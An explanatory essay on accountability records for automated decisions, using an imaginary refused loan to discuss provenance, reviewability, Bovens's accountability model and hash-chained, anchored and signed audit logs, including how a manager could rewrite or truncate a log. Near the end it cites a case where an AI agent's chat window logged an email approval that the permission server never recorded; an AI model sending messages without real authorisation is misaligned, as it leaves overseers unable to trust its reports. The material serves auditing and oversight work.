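# Accountability for automated decisions: the case for auditable records of data and models

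## Automated decisions and the records behind them

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by software, or by a human relying on the software's output. Lenders use automated decisions to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. Canada's immigration service has automated some of its officials' work since 2014. In parts of the United States, judges see a computed risk score before they decide whether a defendant stays in jail until trial. The software may be a short checklist or a large neural network, and the person affected usually can't tell which.

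Some definitions of automated decisions cover only software that acts alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a wider definition, treating automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts that starts before the decision and continues after it. The wider definition is more useful for working out who is responsible because it includes cases where a clerk approves whatever the software recommends and may contribute little beyond a signature.

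Someone may later have to explain an automated decision to the person it affected, a regulator or a court, but often nobody can. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states that when harm occurs, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a model was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release. That leaves little material for an audit, in which an examiner checks what an organisation did against a standard. The usual proposal is for organisations to keep records of their data and models as they work, in a form that other people can check.

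### A refused loan

An imaginary applicant, Ms A, asks a lender for a loan in March. The lender runs her details through a model and refuses. In November she complains. She has a steady job and has never missed a payment, and she wants to know what happened. By then the lender has replaced the model twice and changed its rule for refusals once, and the analyst who built the March version has left the company.

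Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar scenario. A bank launches a chatbot to answer customers' questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, but the bank's underwriters then tell the customer that the recommended product is unsuitable. Months after the launch, a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint, and the compliance team opens a review. The team needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, what its settings were and who had approved them. In many organisations, this information is scattered across engineers' tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

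To explain the March refusal, the lender's staff have to trace steps that began well before Ms A applied. The first was gathering source data, which included the lender's own history of who repaid past loans and files bought from a credit bureau. For each source, a record would give the origin, the date and method of collection, and any licence or restriction on use. These details help establish the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people have done to it since. The American standards agency NIST applies the word to systems as well as data. Its glossary entry *provenance* covers origin, development, ownership, location and changes, and can include the people who made the changes.

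Analysts rarely build a model on raw data. They delete duplicates, drop incomplete rows, join the loan history to the bureau files and decide what counts as a default. Each round of this work produces a new dataset version. Its record would hold an identifier, the number of rows, a summary of the cleaning steps and the name of whoever approved the dataset for modelling. The cleaning steps matter because they can change how a model scores people. If an analyst redefines "default" from ninety days late to thirty, for example, the new version will count many loans that borrowers eventually repaid as defaults.

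The next step is training, in which software adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past cases. The result depends on the data, the code, the settings that engineers choose, and often a "seed", a starting number that fixes the random choices made during training. Two runs on the same dataset with different seeds can lead to different decisions about a borderline applicant. A training record would therefore list the dataset version, the code version, the settings, the seed and the model's measured performance. Much of this takes no extra labour to record, because a small open-source tool by Ojewale and colleagues logs such details while the training runs. They designed it for large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, but the same fields would suit a credit model.

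A model version is the saved output of a training run. Its record would link it to that run and add the test results, who authorised its release, and for what uses. The authorised uses are easy to forget. A committee might approve a model for car loans, and a year later another department might be using it for other decisions.

A lender's model produces a number, such as the estimated probability that an applicant will default. The lender then applies a separate rule to decide whom to refuse, such as anyone above 8 percent. A manager can change that threshold in an afternoon without touching the model, so the lender needs a separate record of the threshold and other settings, showing each value, when it took effect, who changed it and who approved the change.

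The records would also include the model's input about Ms A, which was her income, her existing debts and her bureau file as it stood that day. Bureau files change, so a lender that looks her up again in November may get a different file from the one the model processed in March. If the March file wrongly contained a stranger's unpaid bill, only a copy from March will show it. The log entry for the score would hold the time, the model version, a pointer to that input and the result, which for Ms A was 9.1 percent.

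Finally, an underwriter saw the score beside a recommendation to refuse, and confirmed the refusal. A record of this step would include the underwriter's name, what was on the screen, whether the underwriter had the power to overrule the recommendation, and any reason given. Many technical logs omit what staff do with an output, but Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record this as well as the output itself.

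Engineers call the stored items along this chain artifacts, such as dataset versions, model files, configurations and test reports. Traceability is the ability to work back from Ms A's refusal to the particular artifacts, choices and people that produced it. An audit trail is the time-ordered record of events and approvals that makes this possible, kept so that others can check it later. If the lender bought its model from a vendor, the records are split between the two companies. The vendor, as provider, holds the training records, and the lender, as deployer, holds the records of the threshold, the input and the underwriter's action, so neither can explain the refusal alone.

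### Checking that a file is the same file

Suppose that in November the lender presents a dataset as the one used to build the March model. An outsider has no obvious way to tell whether it has been edited since March. The standard tool for detecting such edits is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is calculated from a file and changes when the file changes.

The fingerprint has a fixed length whatever the size of the file. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits for a single byte or for many gigabytes, and that changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter flips exactly one bit, and the hash then begins 185f8db3.

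NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* lists two properties that approved methods are designed to have. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. (OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on, as reported in The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). They have not named the affected algorithms, but Mozilla understands that the advance concerns at least one public-key system, which is a different tool from a hash.)

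On the day of training in March, an engineer at the lender calculates the dataset's hash and writes it in the training record. In November, anyone who has the file can calculate its hash again. If the two hashes match, the file is the one the engineer hashed in March.

A matching hash is not evidence that the figures in the file were correct or that the lender had any right to hold them. It also doesn't establish that the training run used the file, since an engineer could hash one dataset and train on another. Someone who controls both the file and the record could replace them together, so designers of audit trails link each entry's hash to the one before it.

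### Records from a system and records about it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a study that includes a survey of 100 practitioners, distinguishes between records *from* a system and records *about* it. Records from a system describe how it actually ran: who used it, what they did through its screens and what results it gave. The lender's records of this kind include Ms A's score and the time of the underwriter's click. Records about a system describe how people commissioned, built, tested, deployed and monitored it. They include specifications, risk assessments, validation criteria, approvals and staff manuals.

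This distinction roughly follows the one between what happened and what was supposed to happen. Suppose the lender's risk committee agreed in January to refuse applicants who scored above 10 percent, but someone typed 8 into the configuration. The log from March shows a score of 9.1, a threshold of 8 and a refusal. The committee's minutes show a sensible policy. Each record looks fine by itself, and only someone who compares them will see that Ms A should have had her loan. Cobbe and colleagues therefore insist that organisations record what actually occurs in the process, because a file of policies and intentions can't reveal a departure from them.

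The two sorts of record also tend to be made differently. Software can write most logs automatically, but it can't record why a manager lowered a threshold unless the manager types in the reason. Chappidi and colleagues count such manual entry as "active" record-keeping, as opposed to the "passive" automatic kind. An organisation that relies on its logs alone may have an exact history of what changed but almost no record of why.

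### From record to accountability

People often use "accountability" loosely, to praise openness or good management. Research on automated decisions mostly uses a stricter sense from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, not software. In it, he complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and traced its roots in bookkeeping to 1085, when William I made England's property holders render a count of what they owned.

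Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's employer or principal. In Ms A's case, the lender is the actor, and the forum might be a financial ombudsman, a regulator, a judge or the lender's own compliance department. Ms A could also claim to belong to the forum, since *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that someone harmed by an actor's blameworthy conduct almost always qualifies as a member, with the power to demand explanations.

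Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that the actor could suffer for a bad answer, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. But he avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can be very effective at securing redress without any formal power to punish.

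Under this definition, a record is only material for an account. The lender could publish all its logs and minutes on its website, but if nobody had standing to question it and it could face no consequences for its answers, it would be transparent but not accountable. Bovens writes that transparency "is not enough" because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* reports that those who apply his model to algorithms also see transparency and explanation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

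Records are not strictly necessary for accountability in Bovens's sense. An ombudsman could question a lender that had kept none, disbelieve its recollections and order it to pay. This would be a crude form of accountability, because the ombudsman would be judging the lender's failure to explain the refusal rather than the refusal itself. Good records give the forum, in this case the ombudsman, an account it can test.

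Even then, the forum must do more than read the records. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a description of accountability that includes establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and building the capacity to sanction it. Records help mostly with the facts and to some extent with responsibility, but the standards have to come from elsewhere. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists five elements that must all be present for an accountability relation to exist: an actor, a forum, standards, a process of explanation and the implications that follow. An ombudsman may know exactly how the lender scored Ms A and still need a standard for deciding whether 8 percent was a reasonable cutoff.

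Her complaint raises four questions that need different evidence: which data produced the refusal, which model produced it, who approved them, and what right the lender had to use the data. Version identifiers, logs and hashes bear most directly on the first two. To establish who approved the data and model, the ombudsman needs records of human decisions, with names, dates and conditions. The right to use data is the legal basis, consent, licence or statutory power that allows a particular use, and a dataset with a complete technical history may still lack one. For instance, the bureau may have supplied its files for checking applicants but not for training models.

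Records help least with the last question, whether the decision was sound, though this is presumably the one Ms A cares about most. In the mortgage scenario of Ojewale and colleagues, a full audit trail means the bank does not have to reconstruct versions, settings and approvals from people's memories. Its investigators still have to analyse the logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got unsuitable advice.

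## The case for recording the whole decision process

By the time the underwriter confirmed Ms A's refusal in March, other people at the lender had made most of the choices behind it. They had decided what counted as a default, which bureau fields the model would use and how much risk the lender would accept. The strongest argument for keeping records is that a forum judges an actor's conduct, which includes these earlier choices, and nobody can recover them from the model alone. The organisation therefore has to record them when it makes them.

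### Testing the argument on the loan

Bovens builds the first step into his definition, which obliges the actor to "explain and justify" its conduct. An ombudsman could instead ignore the lender's conduct and use Ms A's payslips and bureau file to decide afresh whether she can afford the loan. Ms A might well prefer that. But a fresh decision wouldn't show whether the lender had been careless or was still refusing other people for the same reason, and a regulator needs to know both before it orders a change. The argument is about judging the lender, so it has little force for someone who only wants the right answer in one case.

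Ms A lost her loan because, before March, someone typed 8 percent instead of the committee's 10. An ombudsman who examined only the underwriter's click would find a person following the screen. But it is hard to decide where the relevant conduct begins. The lender's directors may have chosen their credit bureau years ago, and the bureau has its own history of decisions. Nothing in the argument limits how far back the records should go, so any workable scheme needs a cutoff.

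An examiner can't always tell from the finished model which dataset the lender used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) is about removing the influence of particular training data from a model. It proves that a common training method, which adjusts the model on small batches of examples, can sometimes produce the same model, or nearly the same one, from different datasets. In those cases, the examiner also has to check the training process.

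Other choices are not stored in the model. The threshold is set in a separate configuration, and the model doesn't record the versions that the team rejected. If analysts tried a model without postcodes and dropped it over a tiny loss of accuracy, the file they kept won't show that they had the option. An examiner can still learn a good deal by giving the model pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and comparing their scores. This shows the effect of using postcodes, but not who chose to use them or what they knew. The lender also has emails, the history of its code and perhaps a phone number for the analyst who left, and these may be enough in some disputes.

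People explain their decisions differently once they know about a complaint, so it matters when they record their reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on American cases in which judges review a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court restated in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. The Court reasoned in part that this rule spares litigants and courts from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

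The rule doesn't bind a private lender, but its reasoning applies to one too. Suppose the lender tells the ombudsman in November that it chose 8 percent because defaults were rising. Brandes points out that a reader can't tell a true explanation written afterwards from a rationalisation. The January minutes, which give the figure as 10 percent, would show that this one is a rationalisation. But a committee that expects an ombudsman to read its minutes can write them with the ombudsman in mind.

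According to this argument, a forum without records made at the time will usually have poor evidence about the earlier choices. The argument leaves open which choices to record and in how much detail. Decision provenance, reviewability and traceability are three answers to that question.

### Decision provenance

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) starts from the problem that many services depend on chains of systems belonging to different firms, and each firm usually can no longer track data once it leaves its own systems. Decision provenance would record the whole "decision pipeline": the inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision and its effects. This is most like a manufacturer tracking parts through its suppliers.

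Their example is a faulty sensor whose readings pass from system to system and cause disruption far away, where nobody connects it with the sensor. In Ms A's case, the equivalent is the stranger's unpaid bill, which a phone company assigns to her by mistake. The bureau copies the debt into her file, and the lender's model raises her score. The lender's own log then shows a correct calculation on a wrong input. With records of the data flow, an investigator could trace the error back through the bureau to the phone company, and forward to every other firm that received the same file. The records could also clear a lender by showing that it had checked the file properly.

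Singh and colleagues expect these records to help auditors identify which component or company to examine more closely, but not to explain the model. They also want systems to act on provenance while running. For example, the lender's software could refuse to score an applicant whose data came from a source recognisably different from that of the training data, such as a new bureau with different reporting habits.

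There are two main ways to capture the information. Developers can program each application to record specific things, which gives them control but misses whatever they didn't think of. Alternatively, the operating system or platform can observe data flows from outside the applications. That catches more, but it produces enormous, complicated records and works only within that platform. Neither method can capture what an employee was thinking.

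Cooperation is probably the harder problem. The phone company, the bureau and the lender would each hold part of the trail, and each might be liable for what the records showed. *Decision Provenance* calls for common standards and secure logging to address this, but it is a research agenda, not a working system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) observes that researchers had described what should be traceable but had not mapped where provenance breaks down in a large platform's live recommender, the software that selects posts. It lists such "dead ends" in the code of the social network X.

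### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues take their model from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge reviewing an official's decision generally examines how it was made rather than whether it was right. The judge asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts straight, avoided any appearance of bias and made the decision instead of handing it to someone else. Courts have applied such tests to life-and-death decisions, although human reasoning is opaque too.

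A reviewer could treat a model in much the same way. To find out whether irrelevant factors influenced Ms A's refusal, the ombudsman would look at the factors the designers selected, the training data, the input about Ms A and whatever output the underwriter relied on, and could do so without following the model's arithmetic. The rule on delegation, that officials may take advice but may not let the adviser decide, fits the underwriter well. If a log showed that the underwriter had confirmed 300 recommendations in a row, in a few seconds each, the ombudsman would have reason to ask whether the model was really making the decisions. Cobbe and colleagues borrow public law's method of looking at the whole process and finding the points where a reviewer could check it, but they don't argue that private lenders should meet public-law standards.

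They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Their main additions are the first and last stages, because earlier accounts of machine learning tended to start with the data and stop at deployment. Commissioning records cover why the organisation wanted the system, what it bought and how it assessed the risks. In the loan case, these records would show what problem the model was meant to solve and whether the lender's contract let it demand records from the vendor. Investigation records cover audits and disclosures, including who received what and when.

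Reviewability sets a cutoff with four tests for the information an organisation keeps. The information should be relevant to the people who may be owed an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the detail they need, and understandable to them. If the lender gave Ms A every database query from March, the material might be accurate but useless to her. A page about her own case would serve her better, while a regulator might want all the refusals between 8 and 10 percent. An incomplete record can also do harm by leading an investigator to the wrong part of the process.

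Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", where records are missing because the people responsible for a system didn't think to record its organisational side, not because they wanted to keep it secret. A list of stages helps with that. But the four tests also require someone to guess in advance who will ask questions and what they will want to know, and a list can't fully solve that problem. At the lender, for example, nobody in January expected a complaint about a threshold.

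### Traceability as a principle

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. This goes beyond a link back to artifacts. The paper collects versions of the principle from AI policy documents around the world, derives software requirements from them, and finds gaps between those requirements and the available tools.

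In Ms A's case, suppose the lender wanted to identify people who wouldn't repay, but the analysts counted anyone thirty days late as a default, even those who later repaid, because late payments were more common in the lender's records. A history of the dataset would show that definition, but the ombudsman could see that it was a poor fit for the lender's purpose only if that purpose had also been recorded.

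Each proposal is best at detecting different failures. Decision provenance would reveal the stranger's bill, reviewability would reveal the mistyped threshold and the underwriter who never disagreed, and Kroll's traceability would reveal the mismatch between the lender's aim and the model's target. The proposals overlap a good deal. Singh and Cobbe worked on both decision provenance and reviewability, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest using decision provenance for interactions between systems that a review of one process could miss.

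They differ more seriously over how much to record. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in a platform that observes every data flow, because it is less likely to miss something, though they admit the burden. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because the volume may overwhelm reviewers and the records could expose the people they describe. For a lender, it seems more realistic to record selectively, with automatic capture at the few points where data enters from outside.

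### Governing a model nobody can read

Recording the decision process is useful even if the model is too complicated for anyone to understand. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls the opposite view a category error. Somebody decided that the model was fit for a purpose, and a forum can examine that person's reasons. It can ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives the team considered and why it rejected them, and how the organisation knows that the system meets the requirements in practice.

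One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may well go with a good income, so the model could score well in testing. But nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily learn to dress in whatever way gets them a better score. Reviewers should reject the model for those reasons, and they can do so without working out how it weighs each item of clothing. Engineers in safety-critical fields already take a similar approach when they write an "assurance case", a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system operates as intended.

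Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* overstates its case when it treats information about design decisions as always available, since it also concedes that poorly documented development is "remarkably common". If the lender's analysts tried ten models in an afternoon and kept the one with the best score, an ombudsman may find almost nothing to examine. Kroll's answer is that using inadequate technology in this way is malpractice. That turns the argument into a standard organisations ought to meet, which is more convincing than a description of what they have. The argument also holds as models grow, because the lender still decided to use the model on applicants and can fairly be asked why.

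The approach won't tell Ms A why she scored 9.1 instead of 7.9. Kroll doesn't think it needs to, and suspects that explanations of single outputs can be "just-so" stories that make a wrong result look plausible. Kroll also accepts that outsiders often can't see design records, so someone has to measure a system's inputs and results too. Even good audit data may have no effect if the authorities that receive it don't act.

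### A trace and a justification

The idea reached AI policy in a simpler form in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a report on how outsiders could check developers' claims about their systems. The report said that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design, development and operation. It proposed audit trails covering a system's operation, and potentially its design and testing, and cited the flight recorders on commercial aircraft as a precedent. AI had no detailed standards for safety records, although industries such as nuclear power already did. The report recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry to write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI and publish them free of charge.

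The comparison with aircraft covers only part of what the report asked for. A flight recorder captures what the aircraft did, but the reasons for accepting its design are in other files. AI tools also record events better than the reasons for decisions. Ojewale and colleagues have since designed an audit trail that logs approvals as well as technical events, but according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), current tools capture a model's lineage only partially. The paper argues that lineage has to include policy decisions, such as the safety thresholds and the criteria for choosing which candidate model went live.

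A more basic objection is that a trace isn't a justification. The lender might link Ms A's refusal to an exact model, dataset, threshold and underwriter, all with matching hashes, and still have no good reason for refusing her. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, develops a version of this objection for software that AI agents help to write. Azarang adds justifiability to provenance and traceability. Checking justifiability means judging whether the evidence available at the time warranted a step, and only this kind of check can show that it didn't.

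The step in question is a "promotion", which moves an AI system from one environment to another, such as from testing to live use. Azarang sets four conditions for justifying one:

- The file that went live is the file that passed the tests.
- Everything else that shapes behaviour also matches, including the model version, instructions, tools and settings, apart from differences the organisation has declared in advance.
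- The test results come from this version and not from an earlier one.
- An authorised person approved this version, for this use, after seeing the evidence could exist.

The approval therefore has to come after the test results it relies on. Azarang describes a real release process that had automated tests and a gate to block failures, yet let a system through on evidence that didn't identify what it described. The identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and none of the process's own checks detected this.

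Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms to see how common the problem might be. Twenty of them build and release ordinary software, and 27 serve models or AI agents. Azarang graded each platform on what it records by default.

| Recorded by default | Software release platforms (of 20) | Model and agent platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
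| Provenance record | 0 | 11 |
| Hash covering everything that shapes behaviour | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for the objection because, without such a hash, nobody can confirm from default records that the tested system and the live system behave alike. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms give the setup a fixed version number by default, but this is weaker evidence than a hash because the setup can change while the number stays the same. On one platform, for example, a customer's routing rules can switch the model that answers without creating a new version.

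Azarang also examined 30 public software projects, including 15 chosen because they had adopted tools for linking a release to signed evidence of how it was built. Only seven of those 15 had releases that an outsider could check for the link, and five of the seven had it. Seven others published only source code on the page examined, so there was no finished file there to check.

These results are about record-keeping tools, whose documentation may differ from what they do. Azarang worked alone and used Anthropic's Claude for both rounds of grading, the second without access to the first. The grades from the two rounds differed on 30 of the 108 main grades for the model and agent platforms, but on only four of the 27 in the column about the full hash. The study didn't measure whether test results were fresh, or whether a stricter check would have stopped any bad releases.

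Azarang's idea of justification is also much narrower than the one in Bovens's definition. Such a check would have stopped the lender's mistyped threshold of 8, because the committee had approved 10, but it would have passed an 8 that the committee had approved for a foolish reason.

A forum needs to know the reason for a decision, but organisations can file a record without giving one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and online platforms send these statements to a public database. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and Brandes used a language model to code the statements, then checked its coding.

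Brandes proposes that a decision record should let a reader explain the outcome, see what it may be relied on for, work through the decision again and challenge it. The record must also be true, which software can't establish from the record alone. In Brandes's tests, a false record passed every automatic check. The standard doesn't require the decision to be right. In Ms A's case, a record that met the standard would name the rule, the committee that set it and the committee's reason for the figure, any of which she could then dispute.

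## How an audit trail is built and what it proves

An audit trail brings the lender's scattered records about Ms A's refusal into one log and makes later edits detectable. The design by Ojewale and colleagues has three layers, which capture events, store them and let auditors query them.

### Capturing, storing and querying events

In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters produce an event whenever something relevant happens. One emitter plugs into the training software and produces events when a run starts, saves a model or ends. Others plug into the tools that deploy a model and into the live service. Staff can also add events by hand with a command-line tool that prompts them for the required fields.

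Every event has the same core fields:

- an identifier and a timestamp
- the system, and the person or program that acted
- the type of event
- identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned
- free-form details
- the previous event's hash and this event's own hash
- an optional signature

Staff enter three kinds of event by hand: approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval authorises an action, such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement by a named person, for example that a licence covers the training data. Each entry includes the person responsible, the reason or statement, what it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

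Ojewale and colleagues put these human decisions in the same log as the technical events so that an auditor can compare them. If the lender's approval were in an email and the deployment in a server log, the auditor would have to match names and timestamps across the two. In a shared log, both events carry the same model identifier, and anyone can see which came first. For its riskier systems, an organisation can also treat any deployment without an earlier approval as a fault.

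The store is append-only, meaning the software adds events at the end and never edits old ones. In the open-source tool that Ojewale and colleagues built, the store is a text file with one event per line. Anyone with access to that file could still change a line, so each event carries hashes.

Auditors can use the last layer to check the hashes, filter events by model or deployment, compare two versions and export part of the log. So far the system is a proof of concept, and Ojewale and colleagues did not test it with auditors. They leave to later research the questions of how auditors and regulators would use such a log and whether having one changes anybody's behaviour. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that this is common in the field, with many prototypes but few evaluations of long-term use in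 real organisations.

### Five events at the lender

The table below shows what the lender's trail might have contained when Ms A applied. The hashes in it are invented and much shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

| Event | Main details | Previous hash | Current hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dataset registered | loans-v3, its number of rows and the file's hash | GENESIS | 7c1e |
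| 2. Model trained | credit-v7, trained on loans-v3; inputs include postcode | 7c1e | b094 |
| 3. Model evaluated | credit-v7, with its test results | b094 | 2fd8 |
| 4. Model approved | credit-v7 for personal loans; refuse above 10 percent | 2fd8 | e563 |
| 5. Model deployed | credit-v7 goes live; refuse above 8 percent | e563 | 91ab |

The software calculates the last column with one rule:

current hash = H(event + previous hash)

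Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. The first event has no predecessor, so the design uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. Because each hash goes into the calculation of the next, 91ab depends on everything in all five events.

The software has to write an event in exactly the same form every time, because a stray space would change the hash and cause a false alarm. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), a study of software that permits or blocks the actions of AI agents, uses a standard format for this purpose.

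Suppose that in November a manager fears a discrimination complaint and deletes "postcode" from event two. An auditor then runs the verifier, a program that recalculates every hash in order. Event one still gives 7c1e, but event two now gives 4a77 instead of the stored b094, so the check fails there. The verifier that Ojewale and colleagues wrote gives the auditor the position of this first mismatch.

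The manager could replace b094 with 4a77. Event two would then pass, but the check would fail at event three, which still lists b094 as the previous hash. If the manager deleted event two instead, the check would also fail at event three, because the event before it would now have the hash 7c1e.

### What the chain misses

A more thorough manager would also correct events three, four and five in turn. Each correction changes the next hash, so the chain would end in c3d0 instead of 91ab, and every link would be valid again. A computer can do this in moments, even for a long log, because ordinary hash functions are quick to calculate and involve no secret. Nothing in the rewritten file would show that the chain once ended differently.

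Removing the end of the log is even easier. If the manager deletes event five, the remaining four events still form a valid chain, and the only entry showing the 8 percent threshold is gone. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. They were thinking of intruders, who have reason to delete the newest entries because those are most likely to show the break-in.

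To detect truncation or a complete rewrite, an auditor who replays the chain needs to know from another source that it should end in 91ab. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. This claim is too strong for those two cases because their verifier takes only the log file as input, so it has nothing to compare the last hash with.

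### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The usual remedy is for the lender to send its latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a time-stamping company. The hash reveals nothing useful about the events. If the lender lodged 91ab at the end of March, then in November the ombudsman can recompute the hash from the first five events and compare the two. A rewritten chain or a missing fifth event would produce a different hash. Ojewale and colleagues mention this step, called outside anchoring, as a way to strengthen their design, but the version they built doesn't include it.

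Anchoring is older than the web. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed procedures that would stop people from back-dating a file even if they colluded with the time-stamping service. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested printing a daily hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show its hash in the New York Times.

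Anchoring protects only what the lender had written by the time it lodged the hash. If the lender lodges a hash on the last day of each month, a manager can rewrite that month's events until then. Lodging hashes more often shortens this period.

The lender could also keep two versions of its log and give the hash of one to its regulator and the hash of the other to its auditor. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore want auditors to compare the hashes they receive and demand proof that each new version of the log extends the old one. They also point out that a log nobody examines isn't tamper-evident in practice, however good its design.

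Loan records may have to remain credible for decades, longer than some cryptographic methods stay secure. Bayer and colleagues propose renewing the time-stamp. Before the old method becomes unsafe, the lender uses a better one to time-stamp the record together with its old certificate. Time-stamping the certificate alone, as Haber and Stornetta first suggested, would not be enough if someone learned to make two different files with the same hash.

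### What signatures add

A digital signature ties an event to a particular key. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that text. In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, each writer or organisation can have its own key. If the chair of the lender's risk committee signs event four, a database administrator can no longer rewrite the approval without also obtaining the chair's key.

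Signing each event separately doesn't prevent someone from deleting the latest events unnoticed, though. If event five is deleted, the signatures on events one to four are still valid. In Ma and Tsudik's scheme, the logging machine combines each new signature with the previous ones into a single signature for the whole log and erases the separate ones, so an intruder can't simply remove the last few events and their signatures. After each period, the machine also replaces its key with a new one calculated from the old. This calculation can't feasibly be reversed, so an intruder who steals the current key can't forge events from earlier periods. Events written after the break-in can still be forged unless the machine gets outside help or has secure hardware.

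This protects an honest lender from an intruder. It is much weaker when the lender itself is under suspicion. The lender could have kept a copy of the first key and used it to sign a whole new history, so an ombudsman would still want a hash held by someone else.

A valid signature also shows little about what the signer knew. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent's own chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. Zhao's test requires an independent record of an approval that names the recipient and the attachment. Even that record wouldn't show whether the person understood what they were approving, and the same is true of the committee chair's signature.

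### Proving one record among a million

To show that Ms A's record belongs to a simple chain whose final hash is public, the lender would have to supply every link from her record to the end, which is a lot of data when the log is large. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the proof much shorter.

If the lender has four records, it hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d to get cd, and ab and cd to get the root, the single hash at the top of the tree. The lender publishes only the root. To prove that record three is in the tree, it must hand over the record and the hashes d and ab, and specify whether each hash goes on the left or the right. The checker hashes the record to get c, hashes c and d together to get cd, hashes ab and cd together, and compares the result with the published root.

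The proof took two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Proving that one record is among 1,048,576 therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach compared the two structures for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a random event was present might take 800 megabytes with a chain, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

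If the lender published a root every evening, Ms A could receive her record and its short proof on the day of her refusal, without seeing anyone else's data. In November she could use them to show that the record the lender gave the ombudsman was the one from March.

A regulator may instead need to see every refusal between 8 and 10 percent. Proofs for the records it receives don't show whether the lender withheld others. Crosby and Wallach address this by labeling the branches of the tree with information about the records below them, so the lender can also prove that its search results include every matching record in the log.

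### From a decision to its training data

Once the log is secure, an auditor can follow its identifiers from a decision back to the data. The log entry for Ms A's score identifies the deployment and the model, credit-v7. Event two links that model to loans-v3 and can include the hash of the saved model file. Event one records the hash of loans-v3. The auditor then hashes the lender's stored copies of the model and the dataset and compares the results with the hashes in the log.

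Each step works only if somebody recorded the right field. In the software by Ojewale and colleagues, the dataset's hash is optional, and without it "loans-v3" is only a name that someone could have given to another file. For each request to the live model, the software stores a hash and, at most, a short preview of the request. If the lender kept a copy of Ms A's input elsewhere, the hash will confirm that the copy is the right one, but nobody can work out her income and debts from the hash alone.

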